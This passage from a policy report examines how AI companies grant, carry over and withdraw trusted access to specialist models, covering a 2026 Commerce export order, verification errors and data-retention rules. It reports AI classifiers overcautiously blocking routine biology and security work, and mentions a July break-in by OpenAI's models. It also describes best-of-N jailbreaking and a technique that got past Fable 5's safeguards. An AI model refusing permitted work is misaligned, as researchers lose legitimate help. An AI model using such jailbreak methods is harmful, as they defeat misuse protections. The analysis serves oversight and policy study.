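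GPT-5.5 came out within two weeks of that launch. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* describes how OpenAI later added GPT-5.5's coding and tool-use abilities to the specialist model. By 28 November, OpenAI also offered GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI released five generations of general-purpose models from late April to late November, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2, but its help page listed Rosalind models from only two of them.

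Discovery users were furthest behind. On 28 November they still had Rosalind 5.5, about seven months after the release of GPT-5.5. To check an experimental protocol with a newer model, they had to use a mainline one with standard safeguards, unless their institution also had Trusted Access.

When OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind available worldwide on 11 September, it promised that all eligible organisations "will continue to get access to the latest Rosalind models". A laboratory could reasonably have taken this to mean that its approval covered the whole series. But on 28 November, GPT-6 Rosalind Research was available only to a limited set of organisations in the Research tier. For API customers, OpenAI stated that approval for another Rosalind model did not by itself include this one. The two statements are consistent only if an organisation must qualify for each new model separately, in which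 case the September promise means little.

Research customers could keep using GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research for existing work, which is useful because changing models partway through a study could change the results. In enterprise accounts, the new model was off by default during a two-week preview, so administrators could decide when to switch.

### Upgrading a mainline tier

Approval for Trusted Access for Biology Research should be easier to carry over to a new model, because its terms don't specify a model. But the terms don't guarantee that the next model will allow the same work, so a laboratory may keep its approval without knowing what that model will block. OpenAI may ask for more documents, add limits or suspend access at its sole discretion. It can also change the terms by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the programme.

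Anthropic explained its decision on safeguards more fully when it released Mythos 5.1. Its tests of whether the model could help create biological or chemical weapons included an exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts. Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but fell short of the next risk tier in Anthropic's safety policy, so Anthropic kept the same safeguards. Laboratories can plan more easily when safeguards depend on the risk tier than when Anthropic makes a fresh judgement at each release. However, several upgrades within one tier could together greatly increase risk without any change in safeguards.

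The life-sciences programme also lacks the promise about future models that Anthropic made to security teams in October. As of 25 November, Anthropic repeated that promise on its Mythos page for security teams but not for life scientists. Mythos 5.2 was still available to vetted life scientists by that date, 16 days after its release. Anthropic does not say on the page whether those already using Mythos 5.1 needed new approval.

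Approval that covers several model families helps a laboratory use the best model for its work as new ones are released. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on Anthropic's protein-design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. A laboratory approved only for Mythos 5.1 would have lacked the better model for this task until Mythos 5.2 was released.

### Protein design with general-purpose models

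Results from protein design suggest that restricting a specialist model does not stop general-purpose models from having the same abilities. Many drugs work by binding to a target in the body, so designing a binder is an early step in developing them. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1, a general-purpose model, design binders and sent the designs to two outside organisations for laboratory tests. Across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs bound, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field.

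At these rates, a laboratory that tested 100 designs would get nearly 50 binders instead of 10 to 15, though the comparison is rough because some proteins are much harder to bind than others. On three targets, Mythos 5.1's designs bound ten times as strongly as the best designs entered in competitions run by the company Adaptyv Bio. But for one of these targets, a Nipah virus protein, an entry aimed at a different part of the protein did about as well as Mythos 5.1's best design.

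Mythos 5.1 used open-source tools for designing and folding proteins, so the results don't measure the model alone. But they show that a general-purpose model with suitable tools can do advanced work in this area. If OpenAI's mainline models can do the same, the company has to control misuse through the safeguards on those models, even if it admits only carefully vetted laboratories to GPT-Rosalind.

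This is a good argument for putting more effort into the mainline tier, but it doesn't show that laboratories no longer need a specialist model. To find out which model helps more, OpenAI would have to give GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 Rosalind Research the same targets, tools and number of attempts. The specialist may also have a larger advantage in other tasks, such as planning a cloning experiment, where the first GPT-Rosalind showed its most notable improvement over GPT-5.4.

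### Vetting a laboratory

A company that vets a laboratory needs to know who supervises its work, where the work happens and whether the project has changed. It can't rely on the kind of written permission that a penetration tester gets from the owner of the system under test, because nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone who might catch an escaped pathogen.

In the United States, institutional biosafety committees review much of the work with hazardous biological materials. Boise State University's *IBC Program Guide* requires the principal investigator, who leads the project, to tell the committee about the work, list the people who will do it, and make sure they complete their training. The investigator may not start until the committee approves.

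Stanford University's *APB Charge 2024* describes four biosafety levels, each with its own laboratory practices, safety equipment and facility safeguards. Certain dangerous pathogens and toxins are known as select agents. According to the US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (APHIS/CDC), a laboratory may not possess, use or transfer select agents without a registration certificate from one of the two agencies, unless an exemption applies.

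An AI company can use this oversight as evidence. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* page, for instance, lists biosafety and security controls among the factors the company considers. But much of the evidence concerns physical materials. A group that studies pathogen genomes only on computers may have no committee approval to show, even though it could learn a great deal from a model. And a committee that has approved a laboratory's containment may not have considered what the laboratory's staff could do with an AI system.

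A project can also become more dangerous while the people and the building stay the same. Suppose a laboratory gets approval to sequence a virus from patient samples, and a year later wants to test which mutations help the virus spread. The University at Albany requires researchers to submit a modification for changes that may affect the risks, and its committee can require a new application if the changes are substantial. The Trusted Access terms limit a laboratory to the activities in its application and require it to report material changes, but they set no timetable for approving a change, so the laboratory could wait a long time before using the model for the new work.

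Biosafety staff and AI companies also have different information about a laboratory. At the University of Alabama, the biosafety officer inspects approved laboratories every year and investigates accidents and near misses, according to the university's *Project Registration* page. An AI company can't see what happens in the laboratory, but it may see requests to its models that the biosafety officer doesn't see. If the company required laboratories to report every change they submitted to their biosafety committee, it would learn about new risks earlier, with little extra paperwork.

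*Request for Comment*, a draft policy from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), would apply new biosafety rules to existing awards as well as new ones, starting six months after the final version is published. An AI company could similarly give approved laboratories a fixed period to meet a new model's requirements. This would give them time to prepare without leaving old approvals under old rules indefinitely. The company could also require periodic renewal, as NIH does for access to human genomic data.

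### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI also offers GPT-Rosalind to groups that prepare for outbreaks and biological attacks. According to Coleman (2026), it launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May to sponsor access for developers who build defensive tools, such as systems for detecting outbreaks early. At the same time, it opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners with public-health or biodefense missions.

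OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes several early users. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designs and evaluates possible treatments and vaccines for emerging biological threats. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to use the model to screen mutant enzymes, partly to characterise new threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development, also received access.

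Characterising a threat can be sensitive even when the purpose is defensive, because an attacker might want the same information. OpenAI therefore has to check the work itself rather than rely on the word "biodefense" in an application. The scheme did widen access, though, because it accepted applicants from any country in May, more than three months before GPT-Rosalind became available worldwide.

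The rules on outside users could restrict what developers offer their customers. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants, helps companies screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences, including new designs that may not match any known pathogen. It wanted to test GPT-Rosalind for analysing sequences and writing threat assessments. Under OpenAI's general rules as of 28 November, it could use the model internally to develop its screening system but could not offer customers a product that ran on the model. If those rules also apply to Biodefense participants, they limit how directly the public benefits from the scheme.

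### A laboratory that also secures its own software

Cyber and biology approvals are separate at both companies. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic planned to remove biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers but keep its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's life-sciences programme now works much the same way.

A hypothetical university laboratory in the United States tracks outbreaks by studying pathogen genomes and maintains the server to which hospitals upload their samples. Its head could apply for GPT-Rosalind through OpenAI's academic plan, but that plan does not include the API, which the laboratory needs for automatic nightly analysis. The laboratory would therefore have to apply through an institutional agreement and get separate API approval. It would also need approval under Daybreak to give its two programmers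 fewer obstacles in security work.

The laboratory might not need a cyber approval from Anthropic straight away. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has allowed customers to use its generally available model to look for software flaws, though not to write exploits. If the programmers wanted to use Mythos to validate a flaw or study malware, they would need Defense Access as well as the life-sciences approval that their colleagues use.

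Some tasks involve both biology and cybersecurity. Suppose a programmer discovers that a badly formed genome file crashes the server, and asks the model for a test file based on a real virus. If the programmer has only cyber approval, the biology classifier might block the request because of the virus. If they have only biology approval, the cyber classifier might block it because the file is meant to crash a server. The programmer could use a harmless sequence instead, because the flaw is in how the server reads the file.

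The laboratory can estimate whether a second application is worth the effort. Suppose it sends 900 biology requests, 80 security requests and 20 mixed ones each month, all legitimate. Each relevant classifier wrongly blocks 10% of these requests without approval and 1% with it. If the two classifiers make mistakes independently, the laboratory gets about 102 false blocks a month with neither approval, 19 with biology approval alone and 10 with both. The second approval prevents only about nine blocks a month but may still be worthwhile if one of them would delay an urgent repair.

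### Researchers who cannot get approval

Users report false blocks on routine work. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a researcher complained that blocks had become more common since GPT-5.6, even for debugging code and searching for papers. The notice advised eligible researchers to apply for Trusted Access, which the researcher thought was unavailable outside the United States or hard for individuals to get. A single complaint doesn't establish how common false blocks are, but it shows how a new model can disrupt work that its user considers ordinary.

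*Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* describes a similar problem for a virologist in Taiwan, who was using a personal account and whose university had no institutional account through which to apply. Making GPT-Rosalind available worldwide doesn't solve this, because a qualified scientist still needs an eligible organisation to apply. OpenAI has acknowledged that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

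On 27 August Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted places, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*, but biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus-class models, rather than its strongest ones, for their professional work. Two weeks later, Life.ru's *Anthropic закрыла учёным доступ к Claude из-за риска создания биооружия* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that Anthropic had blocked several scientists' accounts over research that might help someone make a biological weapon. The company could not establish whether the scientists meant harm.

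The forum complaint was about debugging and literature searches. In cybersecurity, Anthropic already accepts individuals for its lowest tier after an identity check. A similar biology tier could allow routine computing and reading for people without an institutional account, while virus modification and other high-risk work would still require a vetted laboratory. Opening that work to anyone with a personal account would be hard to justify, since an individual has no biosafety committee or colleagues to notice a dangerous change in it.

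## Access withdrawn and restored in 2026

Approved users can lose access between model releases as well as during them. In June 2026 a government order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and in August OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after an error in its verification process. Both companies also added security conditions to approvals they had already given. None of these decisions was a response to misconduct by the users.

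### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 pm on a Friday, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department forbidding it to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, reports that the letter contained threats of criminal and civil penalties but no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary.

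Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Customers got no advance notice because Anthropic hadn't received any either.

The reasons emerged afterwards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and Anthropic had refused. He described the weakness as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

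Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), writing that it had received only verbal evidence and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

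If those tests are right, the order removed very little danger. The tests were Anthropic's own, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. But Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had tried the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The finding was also a stronger reason to withdraw Fable 5 than Mythos 5. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards matters because anyone can use the model. The vetted Glasswing partners who used Mythos 5 lost access because of a flaw in safeguards they had permission to bypass.

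Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, since it needed little more than a request to fix some code. A shared scale would make such disputes easier to settle, but Anthropic's proposal doesn't specify a score at which a government should recall a model, and the companies drafting it would lose money from a recall.

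### The return, and who had to wait

The order applied to only two models, so customers could still use Anthropic's older ones. Members of the Cyber Verification Program were barely affected, because their approvals covered only Opus and Sonnet models. A penetration tester could keep using Opus 4.8 with the same relaxed safeguards. Ordinary Fable customers could also go back to Opus 4.8.

Glasswing partners should have been able to return to Mythos Preview if they still had access to it, because Anthropic wrote that the order affected none of its other models. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. The models had been out for only three days, so few customers can have built much on them. The same order against a six-month-old model would have done far more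 damage.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce allows access for a list of organisations and their foreign employees | Still off |
| 30 June | Controls lifted; Anthropic still working with the government to bring back other Glasswing partners | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Anthropic announces that access is restored | Available worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with cloud platforms to follow |

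More than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 in the first stage, according to *The Once and Future Fable 5*. Commerce had considered the risk that someone would divert the model to other uses and decided that the safeguards were good enough for these "trusted partners". It also let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model again.

Foreign partners were treated differently from American ones. From 26 June, a French engineer at a listed American bank could use Mythos 5, but a French bank could not. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the original ban had also covered cyber defenders from international partners. On 30 June, when the law no longer required a licence for anyone, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when its international partners could return. Its announcement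 the next day gave no separate date for them.

Neither Anthropic nor Commerce announced any new checks on users. The government chose from a list of organisations instead of asking people to verify themselves again, which was quick for those on the list. Organisations left off the list had no published way to apply.

Better records might have made the shutdown smaller, because the order did not bar Americans from using the models. If Glasswing members had told Anthropic which of their staff were US citizens or permanent residents, Anthropic might have kept Mythos 5 running for those people. With criminal penalties at stake, the company would have needed to trust the records completely. Collecting staff nationalities in advance would also make it easier to exclude foreign staff in future, so a company would need a good reason to do it.

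Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, which flagged harmless coding work more often. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance within days of its return. Anthropic also made commitments to the government, including earlier access to some future models for testing. Customers planning an upgrade now have to allow for a possible delay from government review.

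### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. On this theory, an order about exports could apply to a foreign engineer's access in San Francisco.

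Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in the order. The regulation Commerce cited deals with military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. A deemed export also requires the "release" of technology, and Fable's users send prompts and receive answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. Commerce had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

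The government could reply that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This is a real concern, which Anthropic itself has raised. But the deemed-export rules do not cover compiled software, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it. The possibility of copying something with great effort has not counted as release before.

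Rozenshtein considers the government's authority more plausible. The regulations define technology broadly enough that they might cover some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But that argument supports a ban only on those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disagreed about.

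Rozenshtein also mentions that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This is good evidence against the order, because there would have been little need for the bill if the law already covered it. On a narrower reading, Commerce could control the weights but not customers' use of them. Commerce would then be restricting Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

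Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The withdrawal did not settle whether Commerce had the power to impose the controls, so approved users cannot rule out a similar order against a later model.

### Licensing without a licence law

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary system for testing new models and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 26 June, the day the first organisations regained Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI released the model broadly after the administration gave its approval in July.

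The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. After what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, OpenAI had reason to treat a request as an instruction. The article's author, Adam Conner, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. Conner wants Congress to attach conditions to that power, including public disclosure and access to the courts.

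The White House rejects this description. An official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The same report cites two people familiar with the matter who said the government was deciding which companies could use the newest models.

The word "licensing" was literally accurate for Anthropic between 12 and 30 June, when the company needed a licence to serve foreign nationals. Whether it also applies to OpenAI depends on how free that company was to refuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news", which suggests that the company would have preferred a broad release.

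The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still could not determine: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Because the last point is unresolved, a foreign electric utility or health service approved by Anthropic or OpenAI cannot tell whether it will be able to use a successor model, even if its agreement covers future models.

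EFF, a digital rights group, also objected to the government's choice of target, noting that models with similar attack abilities faced no export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc" because officials had acted after the release and without agreed thresholds. By the end of June, Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, was warning that restricting access to the best American models could undercut the country's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

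On 3 August five senators wrote to the administration asking for a clearer process (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked how officials will distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a repairable flaw or an unacceptable capability. They also asked what notice a company will get, whether it can submit technical evidence, how long a decision will take and how it can appeal.

These protections would help Anthropic and OpenAI, but the senators did not ask for the same rights for customers. They asked only how the administration would avoid disrupting customers' access. Under the process they describe, a hospital or bank left off the Commerce Department's list would still have to rely on the AI company to argue its case. The company might reasonably prioritize ending the whole ban over adding one more customer to the list.

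The senators warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They cited a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a July break-in by OpenAI's models, because refusals made the American models hard to use for the investigation. A security team can keep a downloaded open-weight model even if it loses its approvals. If approved defenders start keeping one in reserve for this reason, the AI company can't monitor the work they do on it.

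### Daybreak Blue and an error in verification

Ten days after OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, its help page included a new question, "Why did I lose access to Daybreak Blue?" In the 20 August version, OpenAI explained that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It said the error was its own and apologised.

OpenAI did not publish the number of accounts or describe the fault. Most likely, the process had approved people without completing some check. If so, OpenAI had good reason to act quickly, because it no longer knew whether those users qualified. But many of them would probably have passed a working check.

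The users received an email telling them how to reapply. OpenAI would judge them by its current requirements and did not guarantee approval. Users who failed the new check had no further recourse, because OpenAI said that verification did not support "retries or appeals" and that Support could neither change a result nor explain it. Users who could not restart the process, or who finished it and still had no access, could reply to the email.

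Everyone else with Blue kept their approval without verifying again. Two people approved on the same day could therefore be treated differently in August, with one facing a full review and the other none, because OpenAI's system had mishandled one of their applications. The difference was greatest for anyone who had become ineligible since the first approval, for example because OpenAI could no longer verify people in their region.

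These users kept their ChatGPT accounts when they lost Blue, so they could continue using GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard safeguards. Unlike Cyber Verification Program members in June, they could not return to an older model with relaxed safeguards, because Blue covered every general-purpose model and they had lost the whole tier.

Suppose 1,000 people reapply for access, of whom 950 are honest, and the check wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants and wrongly accepts 2% of the others. If retries are banned, about 48 honest people lose their access and one dishonest person gets in. If everyone who fails gets a second attempt, only about two honest people lose access and two dishonest people get in. The ban therefore shuts out about 45 honest people for each dishonest person it keeps out.

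This assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first. But someone with a damaged passport or a name spelled differently on two documents may fail every time, and only a person with the authority to change the result can help. Unlimited attempts would also be a mistake, since a dishonest applicant would have about an 18% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

OpenAI later softened its rules. Under the version of its help page from about 19 November, users can try again if the verification process offers another attempt. Support still cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Users affected by the August error still have to reapply on the same terms.

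### Security conditions on existing approvals

In August OpenAI also told individual Daybreak users to turn on its Advanced Account Security setting and register a physical security key by 1 September. Anyone who first read this in the 20 August version of the help page had 12 days to buy and set up a suitable key. By November OpenAI gave the deadline for existing users as 1 October, so it seems to have extended it by a month.

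A physical key is a small device that a user plugs in or taps to sign in. It protects against fake login pages, because a thief who tricks the user into typing a password still does not have the key. Passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager do not meet OpenAI's requirements, and neither do two models of physical key that OpenAI names.

Some users may be unable to comply because Advanced Account Security is not available for accounts that an enterprise manages or that are linked to a domain a company has claimed. The requirement still applies to individual Blue users who belong to a Business or Team workspace. OpenAI tells users affected by both rules to contact Support.

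Anthropic's new conditions apply to Defense Access from 15 December 2026. Members must use phishing-resistant multi-factor sign-in and stop using API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to identify its account, so anyone who copies it can use the account. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity to a trusted service and receives temporary credentials.

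Anthropic announced the deadline no later than 24 October, giving members at least 52 days' notice. Until the deadline, keys may last no longer than seven days. Anthropic left existing members' older models under their old terms, so a team that could not meet the new conditions in time could keep using those models.

The wording of the 2 December version could still mislead teams about which keys are allowed. In one passage, Anthropic ends the use of "static or long-lived" keys, while in another it states that Defense Access will not allow API keys at all. A team might conclude from the first passage that its seven-day keys are acceptable, and then find its tools cut off on 15 December.

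New conditions like these can help an approval carry over to a stronger model. In the hospital example, moving the team to Model B made its grant six times as dangerous. If better sign-in security prevented five out of six account thefts, the danger would return to its old level, and the team could keep both the new model and all its tasks. A security key might not prevent that many thefts, and it would not stop a dishonest employee. But asking approved users to buy a key is usually a smaller burden than blocking five-sixths of their exploit work.

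The companies treat users who miss a deadline differently. In Anthropic's Console, a workspace that does not meet the requirements stays inactive until an administrator corrects the problem. At OpenAI, individuals who lose approval over their account security have to fix the setting and then verify their identity again, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI also describes cases where a user stays verified while access is suspended, so the penalty may depend on how far the removal has gone. Suspension is the better response to a missing key, because a missing key provides no new information about who the user is or why they need access.

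### Notice, fallback and appeal

The right procedure depends on why the company or government is withdrawing access. The following table is a proposal based on the cases above, and neither company has adopted it.

| Reason | Notice | Fallback | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected misconduct | None before suspension; a general reason soon afterwards | Standard models, unless the account may be stolen | Review by someone who did not make the decision |
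| The company's own error | Before removal, unless the risk is urgent | The same tier during the new check, if the risk allows | Priority review, with a person able to correct the result |
| A new condition | Several weeks, with one clear deadline | Full access until the deadline, then standard models | Automatic return once the user complies; an alternative for those who cannot |
| A government order | As much as the order permits | An older model in the same tier | A challenge by the company, and a way for customers to submit evidence |

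Advance notice makes least sense when a company suspects misuse. An intruder in the hospital's account who needs four hours for each exploit could complete six more during a 24-hour warning. But 24 hours would be far too little notice of a new security condition, because an organisation may have to order keys, rewrite software and train its staff.

A fallback should preserve the permitted work where possible. A malware analyst may get more done on an older model with relaxed safeguards than on the newest public one, which is more capable but may block the analysis. This gives companies a reason to keep the previous model available in each tier for some time after an upgrade. However, they then have to run and monitor two models, and the fallback doesn't help if the danger comes from the user rather than the model.

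Companies have good reasons to want broad discretion. They may need to act before they have proof, and a detailed explanation could teach an attacker how to pass the next check. Reviewing appeals also takes time from skilled staff who could be processing new applications. Users who lose trusted access usually keep access to the public models, so they lose less than they would if banned from the service.

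But OpenAI could still suspend people quickly if it had to give them an answer. It could tell a rejected applicant that the problem was an unreadable document or an account setting without revealing how it detects fraud. Its November instructions already do this to some extent for users whose plan or security settings no longer qualify. The company could also keep appeals manageable by limiting them to people who previously held an approval, since they are fewer than new applicants and have more to lose.

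The August error shows most clearly why users need a way to appeal. OpenAI knew that its system had failed, yet it asked the affected users to trust another automated result that Support could not correct. In June, Anthropic objected to the government's order on similar grounds and asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A government should meet a higher standard than a company because it can impose penalties that a company cannot. But as of 2 December, Anthropic's own rules on withdrawing access do not describe how a member accused of a violation could see the evidence or dispute it.

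## Data retention and the records an audit would need

An AI company that relaxes safeguards for a customer has more reason to watch for misuse, so it wants to keep the customer's prompts and outputs for a while. But a security team's prompts may contain source code, a client's data or details of an unpatched flaw, and a laboratory's may contain unpublished results. Many of these customers have promised clients or regulators that such material will stay on systems they control. They also have a security reason to object, because anyone who stole penetration testers' prompts would learn ways to break into other companies.

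### Why one request at a time is not enough

Some attacks become visible only across many requests, so a company that scores each request separately and discards it at once can miss them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker slightly rewords the same prompt, often hundreds of times, until one version succeeds. If each variation has an independent 0.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 500 has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Viewed together, the blocked attempts plainly come from someone trying to get past the safeguards, although any one of them could be an honest user's request blocked by mistake.

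Stolen accounts are also easier to spot when their activity is monitored over time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse involved stolen enterprise credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour.

Anthropic's solution was to keep customers' data, which it expected them to dislike. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which the company wrote that the retention rule posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. OpenAI responded to the same problem by promising to continue offering zero data retention.

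### Anthropic's 30-day rule and its exemptions

Since 9 June, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its Mythos-class models, including the public Fable versions. As of 4 December, Anthropic's *API and data retention* listed Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as covered. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. It may keep flagged content for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention.

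The Cyber Verification Program extends the retention requirement to other models. A customer with zero data retention can ordinarily use Opus 5.5 without Anthropic storing the conversation. Under Anthropic's rules as of 2 December, that customer must accept retention or hold an exemption to get relaxed safeguards on the same model. Customers can turn on retention for only one workspace. A bank could put its malware analysts there and keep zero data retention for everyone else.

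Exemptions from data retention may not carry over to new models. When Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. By 25 November, it was also letting eligible members of the cyber programme who already had zero data retention keep it for Mythos 5.2. Both statements named particular models, so a security team approved for a successor could still have to ask whether its exemption covered that model.

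As of 2 December, an exemption for Fable or Mythos let a member use every model in the programme without retention, but only for internal work. A firm that builds a defensive product on Claude for its own customers must leave retention on.

### Automated checks on data the customer holds

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic developed with more than 100 customers, lets customers keep prompts and outputs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them.

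OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's existing checks examined each interaction separately. Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. A customer who disagrees with OpenAI's response can appeal and choose what content to share.

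| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Storage under zero data retention | The customer's own cloud account | Infrastructure the customer controls |
| Who reviews an alert | The customer's staff | The customer's staff; OpenAI can act on the category and severity |
| Link to trusted access | Lets members use Mythos without Anthropic storing their data | Generally required for GPT-6 Cyber in projects with zero data retention |
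| Latest status | On 2 December, not yet generally available; on 4 December, in Anthropic's API documentation as an option for eligible organisations | On 23 November, in OpenAI's API documentation as an option; on 30 November, part of the setup for GPT-6 Cyber |

According to OpenAI's onboarding guide, last changed on 19 November, customers must request zero data retention separately from Daybreak approval, for the exact organisation and endpoint (the address to which a program sends requests). To use GPT-6 Cyber without retention, a Red customer may therefore need approval for Red, approval for the model, zero data retention and a working Private Safety Processing setup.

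OpenAI's promise also has conditions. As of 23 November, OpenAI reserved the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, after notifying them in writing. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs that its staff cannot review unless the law requires it. It may instead keep flagged content and have people read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The two companies' policies are therefore closer than they seemed in August, since both offer checks on customer-held data and both allow the company to keep some content when it suspects serious misuse.

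Leaving review to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen a login, because the customer's staff will recognise work that nobody on the team was doing, but not when the misuse comes from the person who reviews the flags or from the whole organisation. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement what it would do if a customer ignored a flag.

OpenAI can at least act on a severe alert itself. But a penetration-testing firm's ordinary work may produce many alerts for exploit development, and OpenAI cannot tell an authorised test from an attack by the alerts' category and severity alone. It might notice a sudden rise in alerts, though an intruder who worked at the testers' usual pace could avoid causing one.

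These arrangements can also change what a team can do. Anthropic promises that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will not affect model behaviour, prices or rate limits. But as of 4 December, customers using its form of zero data retention could not submit new batch jobs, in which a program sends many requests together and collects the results later. A team that scans its code overnight this way would have to rebuild its tools. Customers also pay their cloud provider for the storage.

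### Amazon Bedrock and other platforms

The same tier can have different entry conditions on different platforms. Amazon Bedrock lets Amazon's cloud customers use models from several AI companies. Anthropic's cyber programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default. As of 2 December, Bedrock did not support such review, so Anthropic limited the programme there to organisations with a data retention exemption.

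As a result, a small security firm willing to let Anthropic review its prompts could not use its tier through Bedrock, even though a large bank with an exemption could. The firm could instead use Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data itself and offers every tier, but moving there might mean changing contracts and software. Anthropic planned to let Bedrock customers apply once they could use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

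On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, administrators had to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they used. An access grant there may cover a successor model automatically, but an administrator still has to turn on data sharing for that model before the team can use it.

### What a model name shows

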